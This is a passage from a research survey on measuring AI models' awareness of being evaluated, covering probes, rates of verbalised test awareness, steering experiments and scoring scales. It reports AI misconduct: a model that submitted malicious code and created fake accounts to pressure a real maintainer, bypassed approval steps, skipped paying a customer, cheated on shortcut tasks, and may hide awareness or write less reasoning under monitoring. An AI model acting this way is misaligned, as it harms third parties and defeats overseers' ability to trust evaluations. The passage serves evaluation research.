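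The wording of the questions affects the results as much as the choice of model does. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set can lower another model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the gain from OpenAI's oldest model to its newest. They therefore choose questions separately for each model, testing all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and keeping the best one.

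A second bias comes from the model that took part in the conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts produced by all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Which model produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have had no effect. If a test takes its real conversations mainly from one company's models, it partly measures how well a judge recognises their style. The simplest fix is to use real conversations from the judge's own family of models. Where these are unavailable, Li and colleagues apply a statistical correction that removes part of the bias.

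Even a single model can give contradictory answers about the same transcripts. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from a coding benchmark and from GDPval, a test built on professional work. When asked whether the motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it almost never chose measurement. When asked about the transcripts' origin, it identified more than 89% of them as tests. Both answers are defensible because these benchmarks consist of realistic work. "Is this a test?" therefore combines several questions, and a model can improve at one without improving at the others.

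Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without prompting, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has yet tested. A model could hide its evaluation awareness by deliberately answering badly, and its score would then fall as the ability rose. How often models mention being tested when nobody has asked them is a separate measurement.

### Signals inside open-weight models

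Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can avoid relying on its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer of each model, they averaged the activations separately for prompts that signal a test and prompts that signal normal use. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a linear probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction.

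They applied the probes to SAD's 400 questions about testing and deployment, and kept the best layer of each model. The measure was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7, because a probe that consistently ranks the prompts the wrong way round has separated them just as well. This distance grew with model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues described the growth as a power law:

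distance from 0.5 = c · N^k

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. They proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The law cannot hold indefinitely because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. In a hypothetical case where the distance is 0.1 at one billion parameters and 0.2 at 30 billion, it doubles with each 30-fold increase in size. The formula then gives 0.5 at about 2.7 trillion parameters and predicts an impossible AUROC above 1 for any larger model. A forecaster would also need to know how large future models will be, and companies often keep the sizes of their leading models secret. The probes also detect a distinction between two kinds of text, which falls well short of showing deception.

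The evidence for the law was also limited. Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two models from each of the other families. The largest Gemma didn't fit its family's pattern. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because they suspected the models had been exposed to benchmark data, and those models did not show the expected increase. For one model, changing only the prompt template lowered the result substantially.

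Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the analysis with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly to classify the 400 questions:

| Model | Parameters | Best probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
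| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 52% |

The probe's AUROC rises and falls in Qwen and declines steadily in Gemma, from 0.76 to 0.59. With 400 questions, chance moves these AUROCs by about 0.05 in either direction, which could explain some of the unevenness in Qwen but not Gemma's decline. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the questions and found no sign that they had.

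These results refute the idea that the law applies to every model family, but not the original measurements, since Manek tested different models. The strongest signal came from a one-billion-parameter model that answered at chance level when asked, and only 60% of its answers were usable. A probe can evidently find a difference between two sets of texts that the model doesn't use when classifying them.

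An increase with model size may also occur simply because larger models represent most things more clearly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes read places and times more accurately from larger Llama 2 models. To show that evaluation awareness itself grows with size, researchers would have to compare its probe results with those for unrelated distinctions in the same models.

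The signal's existence is less disputed than its growth. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models it covers, which come from four families.

### Comparable scores over time

A forecaster needs to know each test's unit, its ceiling, whether its designers graded the items by difficulty, and how many model generations have comparable scores.

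| Test | Unit | Ceiling and best result | Graded by difficulty | Comparable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD-mini | Percentage correct | 100%; best 85% | No | 23 models, released 2022 to 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's tasks | Tasks solved | 11; best 3 | No | Two generations of Gemini |
| Needham and colleagues | AUROC | 1; best 0.83 | No | Nine models, tested once |
| EvalDetectBench | AUROC | 1; best 0.89 | No | Two or three models from each of three companies |
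| Probes | AUROC | 1; best 0.87 in Manek's study | No | Different sizes, not successive generations |

An AUROC of 1 may be impossible to achieve. If a benchmark copies a real user's request word for word, even a very capable judge can't reliably tell the copy from the original. The highest achievable AUROC depends on how many such cases a collection contains, and it falls as designers make their tests more realistic.

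Only SAD-mini has a record long enough to show a trend. The best score in TakeOverBench's list rose from 61% in June 2023 to 67% in March 2024, 75% in September 2024, 79% in July 2025 and 85% in November 2025. That is about ten points a year, and the score would reach 100% around May 2027 if it kept rising at this rate. Inspect Evals recommends adding the harder tasks from a longer version of SAD to prevent saturation, but the old and new percentages would not be comparable unless several models were tested on both versions.

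EvalDetectBench's software lets evaluators replace the transcripts as benchmarks and real use change, which keeps the test relevant to current models. The best AUROC rose from 0.83 in the 2025 study to 0.89 in its successor, but the transcripts, questions and models all changed, so the difference doesn't measure a year's progress.

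## Observed rates of test awareness

In the tests in the previous section, researchers ask a model whether it is being tested. Models also raise the possibility without being asked. In one case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. It wrote that this was a "classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour would be, and decided to raise the alarm without intervening. Researchers call such statements verbalised awareness and count how often they occur.

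### The published figures

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Willison (2025) quotes the October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic tested on many variants of three extreme scenarios meant to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 showed many clear examples of verbalised test awareness in all three, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had before it. Anthropic gave no rate, and it withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.

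Later cards rely on an automated audit. For Mythos 5, two AI investigators each ran about 1,450 scenarios, for a total of about 2,900 sessions, playing the user and often simulating the tools. A judge model scored each session on several dozen traits, including speculation about being in a test. Anthropic reports average scores, which rank the models but don't show the share of sessions that included such speculation. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and higher than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another card, Anthropic describes verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models".

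Anthropic's card includes results from AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5, for which AISI had full access to the model's reasoning. In one test, the model worked as a research agent and had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. In another, it continued a transcript in which the sabotage had already begun. Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test in the first, and mentioned it 1.3% of the time in the second.

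*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, whose probes the previous section mentioned, also examines written statements of test awareness. The study gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each, with reasoning switched on where the model allowed it. GPT-5.4 rated the awareness in each response from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower rating when in doubt. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.1% of responses scored above 0.

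AISI reported the highest figure, 96%, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in December 2026. According to 凤凰网, this is the share of runs in one pre-deployment test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. By that wording, a run counts even if the model raises the possibility and then rejects it.

| Published | Model | Test | Verbalised awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Three extreme scenarios | Many clear examples |
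| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's audit | Similar to Opus 4.8, above Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI, opportunities for sabotage | 0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI, sabotage under way | 1.3% |
| August 2026 | Six open-weight models | Honesty benchmark | 0.2% to 6.1% |
| December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | AISI, alignment evaluation | 96% |

Anthropic has published a more regular series, but it measures internal signs of awareness instead of written statements. An AI investigator examines the model's activations during each audit session, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores of 6 or more in 32% of sessions for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36%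 for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

The last three of these models came out within ten weeks, so the series covers a short period. The series also leaves out sessions in which the model was aware of the test but the judge found no effect on its choices. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne reports an earlier figure for Mythos Preview, which privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of sessions. That figure cannot extend the series back because it used a looser criterion.

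### Why the figures do not form a trend

AISI's figures rise from 1.3% for Mythos 5 to 96% for Mythos 5.2, released five months later, but they don't give a meaningful doubling time. The rise amounts to 6.2 doublings, or one every 25 days, and another doubling would take the rate to 192%, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 100%. The rate also depends on how the evaluators built the test and counted the statements, as well as on the model.

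Models show much less test awareness when tests are more realistic. AISI attributes its low rates for Mythos 5 mainly to new methods for making tests more realistic, which use the probabilities the model assigns to certain words in its output. Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious its audit scenarios were, and found that verbalised awareness increased with the rating. In one of the most suspicious scenarios, the model being tested finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to defeat its sandbox's security, while in one of the least suspicious, a user asks about research on money and happiness.

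The mix of scenarios can therefore change the overall rate without any change in the model. If a model's outputs mention a test in 50% of suspicious scenarios and 5% of ordinary ones, the overall rate is 14% when a fifth of the scenarios are suspicious and 32% when three fifths are.

The observed rate also depends on whether an evaluator counts conversations or sessions. An investigator in Anthropic's audit can rewind a conversation and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. If a model mentions a test in 10% of conversations, and each conversation is independent, then about 65% of ten-conversation sessions will contain at least one mention.

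Rates also depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网. Such a model could become more aware of being observed while its rate of verbalised awareness fell. The same could happen as models get better at reasoning without written steps. In the open-weight models, the strength of the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. Anthropic believes the rate of spontaneous statements underestimates true awareness.

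A change in wording can raise the observed rate of test awareness. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to hugobowne.

Finally, training changes the rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports the share of responses with some sign of awareness at several stages of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The share was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on preferences between answers, and 6.1% in the version trained to reason. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after training on example answers and then fell slightly. Two models of the same size can therefore have very different rates if their developers trained them differently.

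### Hits and false alarms

The rate of verbalised awareness depends on both how well a model can tell tests from real use and how readily it voices suspicion. Separating the two requires the hit rate, which is the share of tests in which the model says it may be in a test, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real conversations in which it says so.

If each rate is converted to log-odds, the difference between them measures how well the model discriminates, and their average measures how readily it voices suspicion. Three invented models show how the two can come apart:

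| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination (difference) | Tendency (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| C | 96% | 46% | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Model A has a higher hit rate than B but is much worse at telling tests from real use, because it flags nearly everything as a test. Model C tells them apart about as well as B but flags interactions as tests more readily. If C were B's successor, the rate measured in tests would rise from 60% to 96% with no gain in the ability to recognize tests. AISI's 96% is a hit rate, so Mythos 5.2 could resemble either A or C.

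AISI also directly measured how well Mythos 5 could tell real transcripts from synthetic reproductions of them. Shown the two in pairs, the model was 84% accurate, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8. A model that suspects every transcript gains no advantage in a paired comparison. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned a test in AISI's sabotage evaluations, so a model can rarely mention tests and still be good at telling real transcripts from synthetic ones.

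A model's mistaken suspicion that it is being tested can have serious consequences. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

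Mythos 5 was in a test, but the maintainer was not part of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its written suspicion may therefore have been partly a justification for an attack it would have made anyway. If so, counting such statements doesn't reliably measure even what the model believes.

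### Experiments that alter awareness

Researchers have changed models' awareness of being tested to see whether behaviour changes too, for example by making the tests more realistic. AISI's new methods for doing this nearly stopped models from writing that they suspected a test, but barely reduced their ability to identify the tests when asked. The models could still have recognised the tests and behaved accordingly without writing about it.

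Sabotage rates did not change consistently between two rounds of AISI's tests. In the earlier round, Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. In the June 2026 round, which used the new methods, the rates were 2% and 1%. AISI had also switched to the released versions of these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

Anthropic made a similar change to coding exercises used in training, rewriting them to look more like real use. It had found internal signs that a version of Mythos 5 expected a grader during these exercises, and the signs had become more common as training went on. After the rewrite, the model showed less of certain habits that seemed designed to please a grader, such as drawing attention to its own good conduct. But the internal signs fell only modestly, so other features of the exercises must also have encouraged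 those habits.

A more direct method is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract one, while it runs. In the open-weight models, adding a direction associated with evaluation generally made written statements of awareness more common. In Mythos 5, Anthropic did the reverse on 200 scenarios chosen because models often voiced suspicion in them. It subtracted three directions in turn:

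- One came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed. Subtracting it reduced verbalised awareness and increased misaligned behaviour.
- One came from descriptions of monitored outputs. Subtracting it increased misaligned behaviour but did not significantly reduce verbalised awareness.
- One came from the contrast between a test and an ordinary conversation. Subtracting it had no clear effect on either.

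With the first direction subtracted, the model more readily accepted claims of authority it couldn't verify and bypassed steps that required approval. It often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. The rate at which it helped with weapons of mass destruction stayed near zero.

These results suggest that awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5 behave somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic also subtracted directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, and some of these changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. Part of the increase in misaligned behaviour may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from reducing its awareness of being tested. The test-awareness directions may also carry other information, such as how friendly the model should be.

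Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5) run a simulated vending-machine business. At one point, the model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A test could then make a model look worse than it would be in real use.

### A rising rate as a warning

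A rate of verbalised awareness can be useful even if it can't support a forecast. A rate near 100% is a sign that good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. This is true whether the model can tell tests from real use or suspects that everything is a test, because in both cases evaluators haven't seen how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

Evaluators have already acted on such warnings. Anthropic withheld the Haiku 4.5 results, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model verbalised awareness too often. Apollo Research (2026) argues that rising evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that this becomes harder to detect as models improve.

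A high rate of observed test awareness is a warning, but AISI's results for Mythos 5 show that a low rate is little reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model suspects a simulation.

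A high rate may also be less worrying if the same situation would arouse suspicion in real use. For example, a model that discovered a real plot by other AI systems might well wonder whether it was in a test, so a test that prompted the same thought would be realistic. Anthropic can't yet tell how often this is the case because it lacks records of real situations with comparable stakes.

The rate also doesn't show how much awareness changes behaviour. Newer models behaved better when AISI repeated its July scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, even a rate of 96% would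 not make its test results misleading. cheema argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how far the model meets that standard.

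## Which properties a situational-awareness measure could acquire

Published situational-awareness scores have no unit that means anything outside the test. Several studies contain parts of a better measure, but no published proposal appears to combine all four properties of the time horizon. The case for and against each property therefore rests largely on inference from definitions and from results collected for other purposes.

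### Human time as a unit

Evaluators can measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people only if people can attempt the same task. They can when the task is to infer facts about a set-up from documents. For example, Google DeepMind's 11 tasks require a model to work out its own limits, tools and files, and a programmer could do the same at the same terminal. In a hypothetical set of such puzzles, a person might need two minutes to notice a placeholder address in a log file and three hours to show that a network's replies arrive too regularly to come from real machines. Evaluators could time several people on each puzzle and fit curves of model success against those times, as METR does.

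These puzzles mostly require ordinary investigation, though. If a model's horizon on them rose in step with its horizon on software tasks, a separate forecast would add little. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini hint that the two horizons can diverge, but 11 tasks are too few to confirm it.

Human time is a much worse fit for self-knowledge. People do not divide text into tokens, so nobody can time a person counting their own tokens. Even when people and models can do the same task, they may do it in different ways. One task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) shows a model two passages, one that it wrote and one that a person wrote, and the model has to identify its own. *AwarenessBench* notes that people may recognise their own writing by remembering it, whereas the model has no such memory and must rely on statistical regularities in the text. A person's time on this task would therefore partly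 measure memory.

People can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a human AUROC of 0.819 from Needham and colleagues. But the time a person spends on a transcript would be a poor measure of difficulty. It depends mainly on the transcript's length, and a longer transcript may be easier because it contains more clues. METR had a similar problem with questions about videos. A better annotation would be the time people need to find a particular clue that evaluators have planted, but nobody seems to have collected such times.

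### Evidence and effort as units

Nguyen and Fithian's method works with any outside annotation, and they suggest that human time may not be the best one for robotics. For evaluation awareness, one alternative is the amount of evidence a model needs before it can tell a test from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides part of the definition for this measure. It treats awareness as either on or off at each step of a model's output and marks the first step at which it turns on. An evaluator could do the same for the text a model reads, counting the tokens before the model recognizes the test.

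Suppose each page of a transcript doubles a model's odds that it is in a test. A model that starts at even odds reaches 16 to 1 after four pages. A better model, whose odds quadruple with each page, needs only two. Progress would then appear as a halving time, meaning how long it takes for the required number of pages to halve. Pages are as easy to measure as the reasoning tokens in the *Think Fast* study.

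Real clues are less evenly spread. One inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal a test immediately, so the count may mostly reflect where the evaluators made their mistake. Averaging over many transcripts with clues in random places would reduce this problem. The measure also has a floor, because a model that recognises a test from the first message can hardly improve.

The other alternative is the effort needed to build a test that a model cannot tell from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. An AI auditor plays the user and simulates the tools. It drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the model being tested criticises them and picks the most realistic. More drafts and rounds of criticism use more compute.

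The tested model then compares the finished transcript with a real one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the test as more realistic, so 50% would mean it cannot tell them apart. When refinement increased from the lightest setting to eight times as much (four parallel drafts, two rounds each), the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

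These results could be used to define an "effort horizon" as the compute needed to reach a win rate of 25%, halfway between perfect recognition and guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues do not propose this measure. Sonnet 4.6's horizon falls within the range they tested, but for the other three models the data give only a lower limit. The measure has a true zero and no upper bound, and it grows as models get better at recognising tests. It also shows how much compute a convincing test will take, which evaluators want to know anyway.

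Its weakness is that it depends on the builder as much as on the model. A stronger auditor or a better method would need less compute. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that refinement achieved a 28% win rate for Sonnet 4.6, while spending a similar amount on longer audits achieved only 18% on the same scenarios. Evaluators would therefore have to keep the same auditor and method for years. The content of the test matters too. OpenAI researchers cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues had a new model continue real conversations, and it showed evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic. This approach works for ordinary requests, but records of real use contain few opportunities to sabotage a laboratory.

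Nguyen and Fithian's five questions give these provisional answers:

| Question | Human time | Evidence needed | Building effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the ability? | Inference from documents, not self-knowledge | Only recognising tests | Only recognising tests |
| Is one number enough for ability and one for difficulty? | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Is the annotation objective and well measured? | Yes, if people do the tasks | In part, since tokens differ in what they reveal | Only with a fixed auditor and method |
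| Does it predict difficulty? | Untested | Untested | Yes, for the four models tested |
| Does it mean the same over its whole range? | Untested | Untested | Untested |

### Headroom on a scale without a ceiling

AUROC cannot exceed 1, but signal detection theory has a measure, d′, with no maximum. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest version of the theory for a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. The theory can be applied to evaluation awareness by assuming that each transcript produces an impression of how much it resembles a test. These impressions are normally distributed, with mean d′/2 for tests and −d′/2 for real use. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations.

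The difference between the impressions of a random test and a random real transcript has a mean of d′ and, because variances add, a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

For an AUROC of 0.83, Φ⁻¹ is 0.954, and multiplying by 1.414 gives 1.35. The same formula converts accuracy in paired comparisons, because AUROC is the probability of correctly choosing the more test-like of two transcripts. A realism win rate of 1% corresponds to an accuracy of 99%.

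| AUROC or paired accuracy | d′ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | Guessing |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | Lowest result in EvalDetectBench |
| 0.83 | 1.35 | Best result of Needham and colleagues |
| 0.89 | 1.73 | Best result in EvalDetectBench |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | GPT-5.5 on ordinary audits |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | None published |

Raising AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 adds 0.38 to d′. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 1.08, even though the increase in AUROC is less than a sixth as large. d′ therefore makes visible the gains that a percentage scale would compress into its last point.

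High d′ values are still hard to measure precisely. A win rate reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so GPT-5.5's d′ could be anywhere from 3.1 to 3.6. A flawless model would have an infinite d′. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used d′ to measure how well models distinguish word pairs they generated from ones they were given, and it avoided infinite values with a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. With this correction, a flawless model scores 5.2 on 100 transcripts of each kind and 6.6 on 1,000 of each, so its score depends on the number of transcripts instead of its ability.

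Hard items are therefore the scarce resource, as they are for METR. Most current benchmarks are easy for models to recognise as tests. Three of the strongest models that Li and colleagues tested classified a selection of benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average.

Researchers can make harder items. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which benchmark formatting is equally common in tests and real use, so that format is no longer a clue. The best of their open-weight models reached only 0.622 on these prompts, or a d′ of 0.44. Ahlqvist and colleagues' refined audits are also harder than ordinary ones. Harder items may be easier to produce for evaluation awareness than for the time horizon, because an AI system can produce a subtler test within hours, while timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

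But difficulty has a limit here, unlike in software tasks, because every model scores at chance on a test that is identical to real use. Suppose a fifth of the test transcripts in a collection are identical to real use. A perfect judge gets every comparison involving the other four fifths right, and half of the comparisons involving the identical fifth, so its AUROC is 0.9 and its d′ is 1.81. Although d′ has no maximum in general, the collection limits how high it can go, and the evaluators may not know that limit.

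*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) shows how close a test can get to this limit. Its audits continue real sessions. A judge compares the original session and its continuation each with other real sessions, and the gap between their win rates measures how much realism the audit has lost. A gap of zero is ideal for observing natural behaviour, but it would make the audit useless as an item for measuring awareness.

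When no model recognises an item, evaluators need to know whether the clue was too subtle or absent. METR can usually show that a task is possible by pointing to a person who completed it. The nearest equivalent for situational awareness would be to plant a known clue in an otherwise real session and confirm that some person or program can find it.

### Graded items and smooth curves

A success curve for evaluation awareness would need many items at each of several levels of subtlety, with the levels fixed before any model takes the test. One real session could appear in several versions. The easiest would mention a benchmark in the prompt, and harder ones would have names that look like placeholders, conflicting tool outputs, or two slightly inconsistent timestamps. In paired comparisons, accuracy would fall from near 100% to chance (50%) as the clues get subtler, so the natural midpoint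 is 75%.

Some evidence suggests that such a curve would be smooth. The realism win rate rose with compute for all four models that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested. In another of their experiments, which used a different rule for choosing drafts, three Claude models kept the same order before and after refinement. Their win rates rose from 66% to 83% for Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% for Opus 4.7. However, both Haiku figures are above 50%, meaning it rated the tests as more realistic than real use, and a curve that treats 50% as the end of the scale cannot represent that result.

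Nayan and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They reworded SAD's questions about testing and deployment in several tiers designed to be increasingly adversarial. Accuracy did not fall steadily across the tiers, and even the mildest rewording, a neutral paraphrase, raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. Item-response theory cannot assign an item a single difficulty if the same change makes it harder for one model and easier for another.

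They also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across as many as 37 open-weight models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. How well a model classified transcripts did not correlate significantly with how well it did when format was no longer a clue (ρ = −0.18) or with the strength of the internal signal (ρ = −0.11). With about 34 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would often go undetected, so measures without a significant correlation may still be related. But an observed value of −0.18 is hard to reconcile with a true value above about 0.2, and two measures of the same ability should correlate much more strongly than that. The models were all small (at most 32 billion parameters), and the abilities may be more closely linked in leading models.

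If evaluation awareness consists of several abilities, a combined score depends on the mix of items. In an invented example, model A recognises 90% of tests that have a telltale format and 60% of those with an implausible story, while model B recognises 70% and 80%. A leads by 84% to 72% if four fifths of the items are about format and the rest are about story, but B leads by 78% to 66% if those proportions are reversed. Evaluators would therefore need a separate curve for each ability.

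Knowing what a test is for may be one of these separate abilities. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, told agents that they were being evaluated and found no significant change in their performance on safety tests. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. A forecaster concerned about misleading test results may need to track how well models guess a test's objective over time, more than how well they recognise tests.

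Awareness could also appear at a threshold. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the cheating rate from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. A trend through earlier models would not have predicted the larger drop.

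The experiment covers one environment and two models, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Any recent model can read a sentence that says "benchmark", so the experiment also measures what a model does with that information. Performance can jump on a single item and still rise smoothly across many, as it does on METR's tasks. If clues have different thresholds, the average over a large collection will rise gradually. It would jump only if most items became solvable at about the same time.

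### What a growth rate would take

A doubling time is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. SAD percentages have no true zero, though a doubling time is easy to compute from them. The best SAD-mini score in TakeOverBench's list rose from 61% to 85% in 29 months, so the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.6 to 5.7, doubling about every 16 months. But a model with no knowledge that guesses on a two-option question already has odds of 1, so doubling the odds does not mean that situational awareness has doubled.

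d′ does better, since zero means that a model cannot tell tests from real use at all. How many times larger one value is than another still depends on the assumed distribution. An increase in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.99 multiplies d′ by 2.4, or 1.3 doublings. If the logistic curve behind Elo ratings replaces the normal distribution, the same increase is a factor of 2.9, or 1.5 doublings. The data would have to show which curve is right, and existing collections are too small for that. The zero also applies only to recognising tests. Nobody has defined a zero for situational awareness as a whole.

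Suppose evaluators test a new model every six months on the same items, d′ truly rises by 0.3 a year, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.15. With three models, the 95% interval for the growth rate runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 a year, so the evaluators cannot be sure that d′ is rising. With six models, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44.

Even then they would not know whether the growth is exponential. If d′ goes from 1 to 1.75 over those two and a half years, the halfway value is 1.38 under linear growth and 1.32 under exponential growth, a difference well below the measurement error. The two can be clearly distinguished only after about two doublings, from 1 to 4, when the halfway values are 2.5 and 2. But a d′ of 4 is an AUROC of 0.998, and measuring it requires hard items that evaluators lack. If d′ rises by 0.3 a year, going from 1 to 4 would also take ten years.

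No published series has used d′ or AUROC to score anywhere near six model generations on a fixed set of items. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a power law, but it relates awareness to model size rather than time, and Manek did not find it in other models.

Growth may also be irregular. In Nayan and colleagues' models, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The largest of these gains matches the effect of a more than hundredfold increase in size. A rate fitted to past models would then partly reflect how those models were trained.

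Evaluators probably could not responsibly report more than a gain in d′ per year on a fixed collection. That would still support useful forecasts, because the date when a score crosses a threshold does not depend on the scale having a true zero. For example, evaluators could make a testable forecast that paired accuracy on the collection will pass 95% in 2028 without estimating a doubling time.

The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use also has a natural zero, and OpenAI is starting to track it. In all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, success rates were lower in safety tests than in comparable real situations. This gap measures a possible effect of situational awareness, and it can shrink or change sign while the ability grows, so it needs a separate forecast.

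### Models that hide what they know

METR can usually assume that models try to complete its tasks. But a model that recognises a test may have a reason to hide that it has done so, and its ability to hide this could grow along with its ability to recognise tests.

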